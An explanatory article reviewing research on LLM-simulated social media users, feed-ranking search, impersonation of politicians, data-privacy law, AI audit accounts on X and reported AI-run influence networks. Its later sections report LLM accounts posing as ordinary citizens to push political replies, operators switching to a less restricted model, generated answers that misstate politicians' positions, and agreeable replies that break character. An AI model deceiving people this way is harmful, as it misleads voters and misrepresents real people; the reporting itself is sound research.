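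People also react more to posts at the top of a feed, but they scroll and stop, whereas the model receives all 40 posts at once. LLMs often use some parts of a long input more than others, depending on their position. The researchers therefore warn against relying on the size of this effect and suggest separating a post's rank from its place in the prompt. For example, a program could list the posts in random order and label each with its position on the screen.

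Showing news posts under the names of celebrities such as Taylor Swift and LeBron James added 0.12 news actions per step compared with showing the same posts under the outlets' names. But about a third of this gain came from follows, and a simulated user who followed "Taylor Swift" after reading a Reuters post under her name apparently counted as engaging with news. The prompt also told simulated users that they might see posts from "famous celebrities", which may have drawn attention to them. The researchers know of no comparable human study and present the result as a prediction for others to test.

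### The comparison with YouTube

The human benchmark is a 2024 field experiment by Xudong Yu and three co-authors, two of whom also worked on the simulation. The team nudged YouTube's recommendations towards news and measured what people watched. News rose by 12.0 percentage points as a share of recommendations and by 16.3 points as a share of viewing, or 1.36 points of extra news viewing for each extra point of news recommendations.

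The simulation gave 1.33 with two added posts and 1.11 with four. A user who clicked entirely at random would score 1, because the share of clicks on news would rise exactly as fast as the share of news in the feed. The apparent close match with the YouTube result therefore doesn't show that the model has captured something about people, and the result for four added posts is closer to random clicking than to the YouTube result. Watching a video and liking a post are also different activities. A more informative test would use a human result far from what random clicking would produce.

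### Re-creating the Facebook voting experiment

*Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) uses a more demanding benchmark, a 2010 experiment that showed 61 million Facebook users a message about voting on the day of the US congressional elections. A social message, which also showed friends who had voted, raised turnout slightly, while a purely informational message had no detectable effect.

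The LLM-SocioPol simulator has 20,000 synthetic users with demographic profiles from US census data. The researchers placed them at random in a real Twitter follower network, then used an LLM to revise whom each user followed. Another LLM gave each user a political stance and a general tendency to vote. Users with more education or more demanding jobs ran on larger versions of GPT-4.1. Model size is a questionable stand-in for political knowledge, because a small model's mistakes may not resemble those of a less educated voter.

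In each session, a user read up to five posts, reacted to them and rated their own likelihood of voting from 0 to 4. Some users also saw the informational message, which began "VOTE OR BE SILENCED!". The social version also gave the number of users likely to vote and named up to six accounts the user followed that planned to vote. On election day, the model output 1 for voting or 0 for staying at home.

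Shirani and Bayati ran the simulation with everybody, nobody or a growing share of users receiving a message. Comparing treated and untreated users in the same run gives the direct effect. Comparing the run where everybody got the message with the run where nobody did gives the total effect. The difference between the total and direct effects is the spillover through the network. The table combines these results with those of the news study. The Facebook figures are as Shirani and Bayati report them.

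| Measure | Real people | Synthetic users | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra news activity per point of extra news | 1.36 | 1.33 and 1.11 | Same | Similar |
| Direct effect of the social message on turnout | 0.39 points | 3.9 points | Same | Ten times too large |
| Spillover for each unit of direct effect | 4.7 | 0.4 | Same | Less than a tenth |
| Informational message | No detectable effect | Total effect of 1.2 points, often not detectable in the mixed runs | Unclear | Unclear |

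The researchers suggest that the gap arose because their simulated users saw messages for 30 days rather than one, had no distractions and never met their friends in person. They also argue that the simulated effect is realistic because other campaigns to contact voters have raised turnout by 1% to 10%, but almost any positive result would fit such a wide range. The error in the spillover matters more, since the influence of users on each other is the main reason for simulating a network. A campaign that relied on the simulator would expect too much from the message itself and too little from conversations between friends.

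The design also explains why Shirani and Bayati conclude that stated intentions are a reliable proxy for voting. The election-day prompt repeats the user's last rating and instructs the model to consider it when answering. Real voters get no such reminder, and many people who intend to vote end up not voting.

### Why a famous experiment is a weak test

The Facebook experiment appeared in *Nature* in 2012 and attracted wide attention, so the synthetic voters may simply reproduce a finding from GPT-4.1's training text. This is less likely for the YouTube study, which appeared in a journal in December 2024, after the release of GPT-4o-mini.

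The designers' own knowledge is harder to remove. A simulation involves dozens of choices, such as the wording of the message and the length of the feed. Researchers who know the right answer may keep adjusting these until the result looks sensible, without meaning to cheat. Matching the direction of the effect is also a small achievement, because someone guessing at random whether the social or the informational message worked better would be right half the time.

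Another weakness is that both benchmarks are interventions that worked. All four feed changes in the news study had a positive effect, and a simulator that predicts success for every intervention will always match the direction of a successful experiment's result. A fair test would also include interventions that failed. For example, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed Facebook users fewer posts from like-minded sources in 2020 and found no measurable change in polarisation.

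### Forecasting results the model has not read

The stronger test is to forecast experiments whose results are not yet public. Several researchers have come close to this, mostly outside social media.

Early results were hard to interpret. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 forecast the results of one large behavioural study about as well as 119 experts. The correlation between forecast and actual effects was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the experts. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, but the experiments came from well-known economics papers that the model may have seen in training.

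Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *AI Forecasting*, had GPT-4 play representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and accuracy stayed high for studies that were still unpublished and so could not have been in the training data. This is good evidence that simulated citizens can rank messages. But GPT-4 estimated effects at about twice their real size, as the economist Steve Bickley points out in a commentary on the study.

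Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, estimated effect sizes more accurately without simulating anyone. She gave models the registered plans of economics experiments whose results came out after the models' training data ended, and asked directly for the effects. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's typical error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a forecast that used the average effect in the other papers. The models' ranges were also a useful guide to uncertainty, since they were wider for effects that turned out to be harder to predict.

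If a model can forecast an experiment's result from a description of it, simulating thousands of users is only worthwhile if it gives a better forecast. Neither the news study nor LLM-SocioPol compares its simulation with a direct forecast. A simulation might still do better where people influence each other, but the Facebook comparison gives little reason for confidence.

Registering a simulation in advance does not solve the problem either. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, fixed their plan before running 448 trials and found that a feed ranked by users' votes made synthetic users' vocabulary more alike. Fixing the plan protects against choosing a convenient analysis afterwards, but they state that the study does not estimate effects on people.

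Nobody appears to have published a simulated forecast of how a change to a social media feed would affect people and then run the experiment. The news study describes this as a strong future test. It would be most informative if the forecast gave the size of each effect with a margin of error and covered some changes that may have no effect, and if a separate team ran the human experiment.

### Searching for a better feed

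Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PolicySim*, go a step further and let a program search for a good feed inside the simulator. The synthetic users run on a small Qwen model, fine-tuned on Twitter data. In each round, the program does the following:

1. It lists possible pairs of a user and a post.
2. One neural network predicts the reward for showing that post to that user. A second estimates how far the first may be off, so that the program also tries pairs on which it has little data.
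3. The program shows the posts with the highest combined scores, records the reactions and uses them to update both networks.

The researchers define the reward. To encourage contact between people with opposing views, they use

reward = (difference in stance / 2) × weight of the reaction × (1 − 4 × toxicity),

where the last factor cannot fall below zero. Stance runs from −1 to 1, and Perspective API supplies the toxicity score. Suppose a user at +1 writes a post, a user at −1 replies with a toxicity of 0.1, and replies have a weight of 1. The reward is 1 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. At a toxicity of 0.25 or more, it is zero.

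In a simulated debate about anti-abortion laws, the search raised the share of interactions between opposing sides from 4% to 56%, while average toxicity fell from 0.056 to 0.039. In a separate test, it reduced the spread of a false claim from 40% to 24%. Huang and colleagues measured these results in the same simulator that had supplied the rewards. Their sample of the Twitter network has 924 users but only 302 follow links, so at least two thirds of the users follow nobody else in the sample. A recommendation program has far more control over such users than over people who follow hundreds of accounts.

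Searching also makes a simulator's errors more dangerous. If 100 ranking rules have no real effect and the simulator's estimates are typically off by one point in either direction, the best-looking rule will appear to gain about 2.5 points. More runs would correct this if the errors were random, but not if they were built into the synthetic users. If those users answer opponents more politely than people do, the program will choose rules that bring together people who would insult each other on X. If Perspective misses sarcasm, the program may favour posts that attract sarcastic replies. Testing the chosen rule with a different model and a different measure of toxicity would expose some of these errors before a trial on people.

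The search also moved average opinion from 0.014 to 0.376 on the scale from −1 to 1, towards support for anti-abortion laws, although nothing in the reward favours either side. Huang and colleagues do not discuss this shift. They cite a smaller spread of opinions as a sign of more diverse views, but a smaller spread would suggest less diverse views, and in their table the spread rises slightly, from 0.47 to 0.48.

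### The same tools for persuasion

A user of PolicySim could replace the difference in stance with movement towards a candidate, and the program would then search for the feed that wins that candidate the most support. LLM-SocioPol could likewise help a campaign find a message that raises turnout among its own voters or lowers it among its opponent's.

Bickley describes a direct test of this risk, in which Ashokkumar and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 could pick out social media posts likely to reduce people's willingness to get a COVID vaccine. A model that refuses to write such a post may still help someone choose the most harmful one from a list, so Bickley argues that safeguards must cover more than obviously harmful requests.

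Predictions about individuals are still weak. In *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, synthetic versions of Serbian participants predicted which posts the real participants would like, with a score of 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers are more worried by how easy the method is to use than by its accuracy, since it needs no training data and little expertise. Someone running thousands of these agents could gain useful information about an audience even if many individual predictions were wrong.

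The errors in effect size described above also matter less to a propagandist than to a regulator. A regulator has to know whether a new feed would reduce hostility by 10% or 1% to judge whether the change is worth making. A propagandist choosing between 20 slogans only needs to know which is likely to work best, and can test the most promising ones cheaply with real adverts.

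## Copying named politicians and private users

The Trier study and Helm and colleagues had models write in the name of real politicians but did not ask the public whether the results were believable. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) asked 948 British people about this in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*. On average, participants found a model's answers more authentic than those the politicians and other guests had given on television, although about half of the generated answers differed from the real ones in content. They later published the study in a journal as *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (2026), where they examined those differences more closely.

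### Answering for the panel

On the BBC programme *Question Time*, audience members question a panel about the week's news. The researchers took 520 answers by 112 panellists from 30 episodes broadcast in 2020 and 2021. Half the panellists were politicians, and the rest included business people, journalists and medical experts.

GPT-4 Turbo then answered the same questions in the panellists' names. Its prompt contained the question, the first paragraph of the panellist's Wikipedia article and an instruction to write about 200 words in a conversational tone. It included none of the panellist's earlier statements. A short persona like this worked badly for ordinary users replying on X, but a model's training data probably includes a good deal about a well-known politician.

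The researchers did not tell participants at first that a machine had written some of the answers. They assigned each participant at random to one of three comparisons:

1. Participants saw one answer, real or generated, with the speaker's name.
2. They saw the real and the generated answer side by side.
3. They saw one answer with the speaker's name and biography. Some of the real answers appeared under the name of another panellist, chosen at random.

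Participants in the first two groups rated authenticity (how likely the speaker was to have really said this), coherence (logical flow) and relevance to the question. The third group rated only authenticity.

### What an effect size of 0.66 means

The 2024 paper reports the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread. If the standard deviation is 0.9 points on a five-point scale, a d of 0.66 is a gap of about 0.6 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. All the figures below favour the generated answers.

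| | Authenticity | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 0.66 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Side by side | 0.22 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| One answer with biography | 0.28 | | |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.66 means that a randomly chosen generated answer would seem more authentic than a randomly chosen real one about 68% of the time. The side-by-side figure instead measures how far the average preference was from neutral, and a d of 0.22 would mean that about 59% of the comparisons leaned towards the generated answer. The generated answers therefore had a modest advantage in authenticity, but many real answers still did better. The researchers averaged two participants' ratings of each answer, which evens out individual differences and makes d somewhat larger than it would be for single readers.

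The 2026 version replaces d with a rank correlation, which suits five-point scales better. For authenticity, the correlation is 0.55 for single answers and 0.28 for side-by-side answers, so the conclusion is the same.

Participants paid some attention to the named speaker, since they rated real answers as less authentic under the wrong name than under the right one (d = 0.46). People who knew a speaker well rated answers much as everyone else did, but this group was too small for a firm conclusion.

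At least one panellist was an exception. Andy Burnham's real answers seemed more authentic than the imitations, according to the University of Passau's *Passau study receives broad media coverage*. The average panellist contributed fewer than five answers, so a single exception could easily be chance.

### Believable answers with the wrong content

In the side-by-side comparison, participants also judged whether the two answers had the same content. They found 255 of the 520 pairs dissimilar and about a third similar. Similarity had almost no relation to authenticity (a correlation of −0.16), so answers that differed from what the person had said were no less believable.

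Herbold and colleagues examined 50 of the dissimilar pairs by hand.

| How the two answers compared | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both answered the question and took the same position | 16 |
| Both answered a question that required no position | 5 |
| Both answered the question but took different positions | 13 |
| Only the generated answer addressed the question | 14 |
| Only the real answer addressed the question | 2 |

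They estimate from this that about 13% of generated answers took a different position from the real one. With a sample of 50, the true share could plausibly be between 8% and 19%. The estimate also assumes that none of the pairs participants judged similar or neutral contained reversed positions.

The model also answered 14 questions that the politicians did not. Politicians often avoid a question on purpose, and if these answers are counted too, the share of misrepresentation rises to about a quarter of all answers.

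Suppose someone asks an opposition politician whether she would raise income tax, and she talks about the government's record instead. A language model that imitates her fluently might answer that "those with the broadest shoulders" should pay a little more. People could share this as a real quotation, and she would have to deny a position she had been careful not to express. A clumsier imitation, such as "As a politician, I support higher taxes", would fool hardly anyone.

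The same error can occur in a simulation, and a researcher who checks only whether the synthetic politician's posts are believable will not notice that they take the opposite side from the real politician. The synthetic citizens will then react to a position the real politician does not hold. Comparing the posts with the politician's past statements or votes would be a better check.

The researchers did not tell the model which position to take, so it is still unknown whether people would believe an answer written to push a false position.

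### Was it a fair comparison?

The real panellists spoke live on national television, without time to polish their replies, while the model produced written text. Several participants pointed this out in their comments, and Herbold and colleagues accept that the live setting may explain why the real answers were less coherent. They ruled out length and spelling mistakes as explanations for the difference in authenticity, but not every other factor.

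The objection is strong for coherence, where the gap was largest. It could also affect authenticity, because a reader who finds an answer clear may rate it more highly on everything. But tidy prose should look less like something said in a live debate, and participants still found it more authentic. The wrong-name comparison avoids the problem because both sides are transcripts of live speech. It shows that participants noticed a poor fit between answer and speaker, but not how the model would compare with a politician's own written text.

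Politicians' posts on X would be a fairer comparison, because they are also written and their authors can edit them. In a second test, an editor could remove the false starts from the transcripts before anyone rates them.

Participants also missed clear differences in style. The real speakers used phrases like "I think" far more often, and the model repeated more words from the question. In the 2024 paper, Herbold and colleagues mention early work in which a classifier distinguished real answers from generated ones with 89% accuracy. As with the Reddit threads, software could detect differences that readers missed.

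At the end of the survey, more than 85% of participants wanted any use of AI in public debates to be made explicit. They were divided on regulation in general, and over 90% did not change their opinions after learning that a model had written some of the answers.

### The people whose replies train the models

A politician can correct a false quotation in public, but most people who reply to politicians have a much smaller audience, and few would suspect that a model had learned from their posts. Münker and colleagues acknowledge that the users in their data did not explicitly consent to this use of their posts. They warn that someone could use the technique to fabricate posts and attribute them to real people, with risks ranging from a damaged reputation to identity theft.

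Schwager and colleagues are particularly concerned that fine-tuned models do well with only five to ten of a user's past replies, since an impersonator could copy these from a public account. Their results suggest that such imitations would be fairly generic, because most of the improvement came from learning how people on X reply in general. But a generic imitation could still harm the person imitated, because, as the *Question Time* study shows, an answer can be believable without matching what the person thinks.

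Münker and colleagues considered avoiding the problem by inventing users, but rejected the idea. Their argument has four steps:

1. Researchers can apply a simulation's findings to the real world only if they have shown that the simulation is realistic.
2. To show this, they have to replicate the behaviour of individuals, which requires those individuals' data.
3. Invented personas cannot replace the data, because only real data can show whether the personas are realistic.
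4. Once a persona has passed such a test, it is again a close replica of a real user.

They conclude that nobody can show that a simulation is realistic without using real people's data. The third step of their argument is convincing, but whether the second and fourth hold depends on what the simulation is for.

### Aggregate checks and volunteers

A researcher who wants to know how much hate speech a new feed would produce does not need to copy any particular person. A thousand invented users could match a thousand real ones in how often they reply, how long their replies are and how many of those replies are hostile, even if none of them resembled a real person. The fourth step therefore doesn't hold for this kind of test.

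Errors can cancel out in aggregate checks, as they did when DeepSeek imitated X users from their political leaning alone. Comparing smaller groups would expose such errors but also bring back the privacy problem. Dividing the 1,186 users in that study by three political leanings, four levels of activity, five main topics and two usual tones would give 120 groups of about ten people each. An unusual group might contain only one person, and publishing its figures could reveal who it was. Validation therefore conflicts with privacy more as the groups get smaller, and researchers can choose how much detail they need.

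Researchers could test models on individual volunteers who consent. Schwager and colleagues tested their models on 650 users per language. The *Question Time* researchers recruited 948 people in nine days through an online panel, so recruiting a group of 650 seems realistic, although people who often argue with politicians would be harder to find. Volunteers could also share records of what appeared in their feeds. According to CORDIS, the outputs of the Trier group's EU project include a set of donated data prepared for public release.

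People who insult politicians from anonymous accounts are unlikely to volunteer for a study, so a simulation tested only on volunteers may produce replies that are too polite. Researchers could check for this by comparing volunteers with other users in aggregate. Volunteers also can't consent on behalf of other private people whose posts appear in their history.

More data about each volunteer would not guarantee a good imitation either. The Living Library summarises a paper by Tianyi Peng that built LLM versions of people from their answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes, mostly attitudes and intentions rather than posts on X, the correlation between the real and simulated answers averaged only 0.20.

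A third option is to use real data without publishing it. The researchers could keep the test replies on a secure computer, let other teams submit models to be tested there, and then publish only the scores. This would not solve the problem of consent, but other teams could check results without receiving anyone's posts. The Trier argument shows that somebody has to use real data, but not that everyone must have it for full validation.

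### What the researchers released

Researchers from the same project have made different decisions about what to publish.

| Work | Made public |
|---|---|
| Sittar and colleagues, 2025 | Fine-tuned models for posts and replies, and code |
| Münker and colleagues, *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, February 2026 | 1,000 samples of real posts and replies per language, with generated replies |
| Münker and colleagues, *Don't Trust Generative Agents*, March 2026 | Code and aggregate statistics only |

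In the March paper, Münker and colleagues withhold the data and the "fitted models of individual users", and accept that this makes their results harder to replicate. But each sample in the February dataset contains three earlier exchanges and the user's real reply to a fourth post. The dataset therefore contains up to 4,000 real replies per language, and the researchers acknowledge that the people who wrote them did not give explicit consent. Removing usernames would offer limited protection, because anyone can search online for the exact wording of a reply.

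The models that Sittar and colleagues describe were on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, in 2025. The file list for Muenker's *TWON-Agent-OSN-Post-de* includes the trained weights for German posts, under Meta's Llama licence. *TWON Agent OSN Replies de* is one of four models in a public collection on the site. Schwager has also published an 8-billion-parameter model there, based on the newer Qwen3.

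The withheld models may differ from the public ones, but the March paper and the four older models use the same small Llama model for the same two tasks. Withholding a model protects people less if a similar one is already public, and deleting the public one later would not remove the copies that others have downloaded.

The documentation for Muenker's *TWON-Agent-OSN-Post-en* has only the words "More information needed" in its sections on training data and intended uses. Someone who downloads the model does not learn from the page where the posts came from or that the people who wrote them had not agreed to their use in training.

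The German reply model may also have memorised some of its training posts. The typical probability it gave to the correct next token in the evaluation texts rose from about 10% to 58% during training, calculated from the loss published on the model's page. In the Trier study, a model of this kind was poor at predicting new German replies, so these evaluation texts were probably easier to predict. They may have contained a lot of fixed prompt wording, or posts that the model had also seen in training. If they contained training posts, the model might be able to repeat some of them. Before releasing such a model, researchers could give it the beginnings of training posts and count how many it completes word for word.

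Herbold and colleagues chose a middle course with their *Question Time* transcripts, which they share only with other researchers and only on request.

### The law and X's terms

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a post is personal data if its author is identifiable, even if anyone can read it. Consent is only one possible legal basis for using personal data, so using someone's posts without it is not automatically illegal. A university, for example, may be able to rely on a task in the public interest.

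The GDPR treats political opinions as sensitive, so using them requires an additional justification. One applies if the person has "manifestly made public" the information, and another covers research under a law with suitable safeguards. The first fits an openly partisan reply better than a political leaning a classifier inferred from 50 posts. The GDPR also protects American users when a German university studies them.

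Releasing a model also raises the question of whether the model itself is anonymous. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely to let anyone identify the people whose data it was trained on or extract that data. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, including to the definition of personal data, so the details may change.

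In June 2025, X changed its developer agreement to prohibit using its posts to train or fine-tune foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on. The Trier researchers had collected their data two years earlier. Read literally, the ban covers fine-tuning Llama on real replies, which the researchers recommend, but not placing a user's past replies in a prompt.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers can ask large platforms directly for publicly accessible data. For other data, a national regulator must first approve the researchers and their project, which has been possible since October 2025. In both cases, the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to civic discourse, and the researchers must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data. A study of replies to German members of parliament would fit these conditions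 more easily than one of replies to American senators.

The second route could provide records of what users saw, which the Trier researchers needed to tell whether a user had ignored a post or never seen it. But the act does not mention training models, so permission to study the data would not settle whether researchers may fine-tune a model on it or release that model. Even public data has been difficult to access. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to it.

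## Synthetic accounts on the real X

Synthetic users can also run accounts on X itself, where they encounter real people. Researchers have used such accounts to read the feed and record which posts X's ranking puts in it. Other operators, mostly unidentified, have used them to reply to politicians and journalists while posing as ordinary citizens.

### An audit with 14 personas

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues had GPT-4o operate accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. They planned 1,120 accounts, 80 for each of 14 personas, but many failed X's verification and only 826 ran. Each persona combined demographic details with one of the political types that Pew Research Center uses to describe American voters.

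The accounts browsed in sessions of about ten minutes, half of them on the For You feed and half on the Following feed. For every post, GPT-4o chose whether to like it, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it. The researchers recorded X showing a post to an account more than 200,000 times.

All accounts with the same persona used the same prompt, but the researchers divided them into four groups. In the baseline group, the account's details matched the persona. In each of the others, the researchers changed one detail that X could see or guess:

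- **Location:** the US state from which the account seemed to connect.
- **Age:** the birth date entered at registration.
- **Gender:** the gender suggested by the display name.

One persona, for example, is a right-leaning man from Arizona aged 30 to 49. Some of his accounts seemed to be in Texas, some gave a birth date that made him 65 or older, and some had a woman's name. Because the prompt stayed the same, a consistent difference between the accounts' feeds would show that X responds to the detail that changed.

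On average, the changes made little difference. None significantly affected how much more political content For You contained than Following. Across six types of content, two of the 18 average effects were significant at the 5% level, but neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. Some were increases and others decreases, so Morosini and colleagues conclude that X treats the same detail differently for different kinds of user.

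The evidence for this is thin, with about 15 accounts per group, and the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. Their data contain an accidental check. One persona's original and changed locations were both in California, and the program set locations by state, so X should have received the same location both times. Any apparent effect of location on that persona's feed would be noise.

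### For You compared with Following

The comparison of the two feeds gave clearer results. Morosini and colleagues define amplification as

(share of posts in For You / share in Following − 1) × 100%.

Political posts made up 38.0% of the Following feed and had an amplification of 14.2%, so they made up about 43.4% of For You. The other figures in the For You column below were calculated the same way.

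| Type of post | Following | For You | Amplification, left-leaning personas | Amplification, right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

The For You feed contained more right-leaning posts whichever side the persona was on. Left-leaning personas did not see more left-leaning posts, as they would have if X simply gave people more of what they agreed with.

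The 80% rise in toxic posts for left-leaning personas warrants more caution. Toxic posts were rare, and their share across all accounts rose by only 1.5 percentage points. Before the audit began, GPT-4o had chosen which of X's suggested accounts each persona would follow. If it picked polite accounts for the left-leaning personas, even an average selection of other posts would look toxic in comparison. Morosini and colleagues do not give the two groups' starting levels, and the groups contain only eight and six personas.

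### Can a persona stand in for a user?

The accounts did not behave much like people. They opened the replies under 57% of the posts, liked 6% and followed only 13 authors in more than 243,000 decisions. The prompt included an instruction to react to at least one post in five, but GPT-4o had no memory of earlier posts, so it could not count how many it had reacted to.

Morosini and colleagues argue that their method needs only behaviour that stays the same across a persona's accounts and is realistic enough for X to personalise the feed, not a faithful imitation. This argument works well for the comparisons of age, gender and location, because every group behaved in the same odd way, but less well for the comparison of feeds. An account that keeps opening the arguments under angry posts may lead X to show it more such posts, and the researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o's tendencies may have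 affected the size of the amplification.

The timing suggests that these habits were not the main cause. On the accounts' first day, when X had little behaviour to learn from, amplification was already 38% for toxic posts and 30% for right-leaning ones, compared with 39% and 23% over the whole period. The audit may therefore mainly describe the feed X gave to new accounts in an unusual month, and long-standing users may have seen something different.

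An earlier audit, *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), set up 120 accounts without LLMs and defined their politics only by whom they followed. The accounts did almost nothing else, which avoided artificial behaviour. Such accounts are easier to compare, but they can't show how X responds to what a user does.

An experiment with human users is consistent with the newer audit. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and Widmer (2026) randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. According to Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), the experiment involved nearly 5,000 users, and the shift persisted after people returned to a chronological feed. Researchers can use synthetic accounts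 to record the posts that might cause such a shift, but not to measure the shift itself, because the accounts have no opinions.

### What the audit did to X

The audit accounts wrote nothing, but they gave 14,095 likes, about 17 per account. The users who received these likes had no way to know that they came from a program. This is a tiny disturbance on a platform of X's size, but a much larger audit could affect which posts become popular and so change the feed it was meant to measure.

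The researchers also disguised the automation so that X would not suspend the accounts. They obtained an exemption from ethics review, and a law clinic advised them about breaking X's terms. They say that letting the accounts write posts would need much more careful oversight, because the text could affect real people.

### 686 accounts in the replies

Someone had already done this in the same election without any oversight. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024), a report from Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, identified at least 686 accounts that used LLMs to write replies in favour of conservative candidates and causes. By the end of September 2024, the accounts had published more than 130,000 posts, all of them replies to other users.

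The accounts replied to politicians such as the Democratic senator Sherrod Brown, and to other people's posts about the presidential race, at least five Senate races and one House race. In two Republican primaries, they attacked one Republican on behalf of another. Most of the political replies gave opinions, and few contained outright falsehoods. Many other replies were about sport, probably to make the accounts look normal. The accounts did not respond when people answered them.

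The accounts' mistakes revealed the use of AI, though Linvill and Warren do not explain how they first found the network. One account told Senator Brown that it was "an AI language model trained by OpenAI". In June, the operators switched to Dolphin, a model with fewer restrictions, which sometimes added notes about how well a reply followed its instructions. In one note, it wrote that, as requested, the post did not mention Israel.

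Mistakes like these expose careless operators. An operator who read the replies before posting them would have removed the notes, so the networks that researchers know about may be the more careless ones.

The replies got little engagement. By mid-September they had received 3,131 likes and 2,453 reposts, roughly one reaction for every 23 posts. The accounts had an average of 24 followers, and most of those followers were apparently fake. Nobody has publicly identified the operator. Linvill and Warren think the network was too elaborate for a lone enthusiast, and its mix of candidates and issues does not suggest a foreign government.

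### A network that took both sides

Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes a similar network of at least 400 accounts, which mostly supported the second Trump administration. Alethea sells tools for detecting such campaigns, so it has an interest in making the campaigns look threatening, but the report reproduces many of the posts.

Over 90 days, the network published an average of 390 posts a day, about one per account. It replied to media outlets and influencers, often within 15 minutes, and was active mainly during American office hours on weekdays. Its replies varied in wording, which made the network harder to find than one that pastes identical text. But many of the accounts were created on the same dates, some shared a profile picture, and several misspelt the name of the White House press secretary they were praising. One account posted an error message that Alethea reproduced word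 for word with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. X suspended at least 70 of the accounts during the investigation.

The network's accounts also posted contradictory messages. Between January and May 2025, some praised the television presenter Rachel Maddow, others criticised her, and at least one did both. In July, the US Justice Department announced that it would not release a "client list" of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Some accounts defended the decision, while others attacked Trump and his attorney general, Pam Bondi. One account that had praised Bondi in May was alleging a cover-up by July.

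Alethea suggests that the LLM was following wider trends in news and social media, not a fixed script. A simpler possibility is that each reply agreed with the post above it, as Gemma 3 did when it answered "Exactly!" to a post its persona should have opposed. The synthetic supporters would then have disagreed with each other when the influencers disagreed about Epstein. If so, the operators had the same trouble keeping synthetic users in character as researchers do.

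### Existing, being seen and changing minds

News reports about such networks often conflate the claims that the accounts exist, that people read them, and that they change opinions or votes. The evidence that the accounts exist is strong, and it has grown in 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation into AI agents that ran fake accounts for groups in China, Iran and Israel. According to US officials, the agents handled every stage of a campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. IntelEye, an Israeli company, had about 1,000 working accounts that posted for and against Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli elections. The company says that this was defensive research and that the accounts had little success.

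In August 2026, X announced that it had found 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. According to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*, only 200 of them were posting about AI data centres in a way that might manipulate the American debate. Those 200 probably used ChatGPT for images, but this does not show that LLMs ran the other 199,800.

The second claim is true in a limited sense. An account with no followers can still be seen if it replies under a popular post, and a typical reply from the Clemson network got several dozen views. At 30 views each, 130,000 replies would have had about 4 million views. But many of those views would have been of replies about sport, and a view does not mean anyone read the text. Futurism reports that Linvill told NBC News the accounts in the 2025 network were there "to just be occasionally seen".

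Averages can also obscure the few accounts that do much better. VPN Central's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online* describes a study by the company Two Six Technologies, which examined pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts. The typical account got one reaction for every 3 to 50 posts, a range that includes the Clemson network. But about 15 pro-Russian accounts a year had tens of thousands of followers and got 17 to 22 reactions per post. Fifteen such accounts may well reach more people than hundreds without followers, so the number of accounts in a network is a poor measure of its audience.

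There is almost no direct evidence for or against the third claim. Both candidates whom the Clemson network supported in Republican primaries lost, but they might have lost by more without it. Linvill thought that AI-written posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters in 2024, according to Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024). His judgement is sensible, but he based it on low engagement and did not measure anybody's opinions or votes. If one in every 10,000 of those 4 million views had changed a vote, the network would have changed 400 votes across the country, far too few to notice in the results.

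Researchers could test the effect of suspected AI replies by hiding them from a random half of volunteers. They should ask all the volunteers how popular they think each candidate is, as well as whom they support. Linvill and Warren compare the replies to yard signs, which are meant to make a candidate look popular, and that impression could change without changing anyone's vote.

### The warning about AI swarms

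Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), a group of 22 researchers and public figures that includes the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, are much more worried about the future. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026, they warn of groups of AI agents that work together and adapt to the people they meet. They also write that the "ultimate impact is not predetermined".

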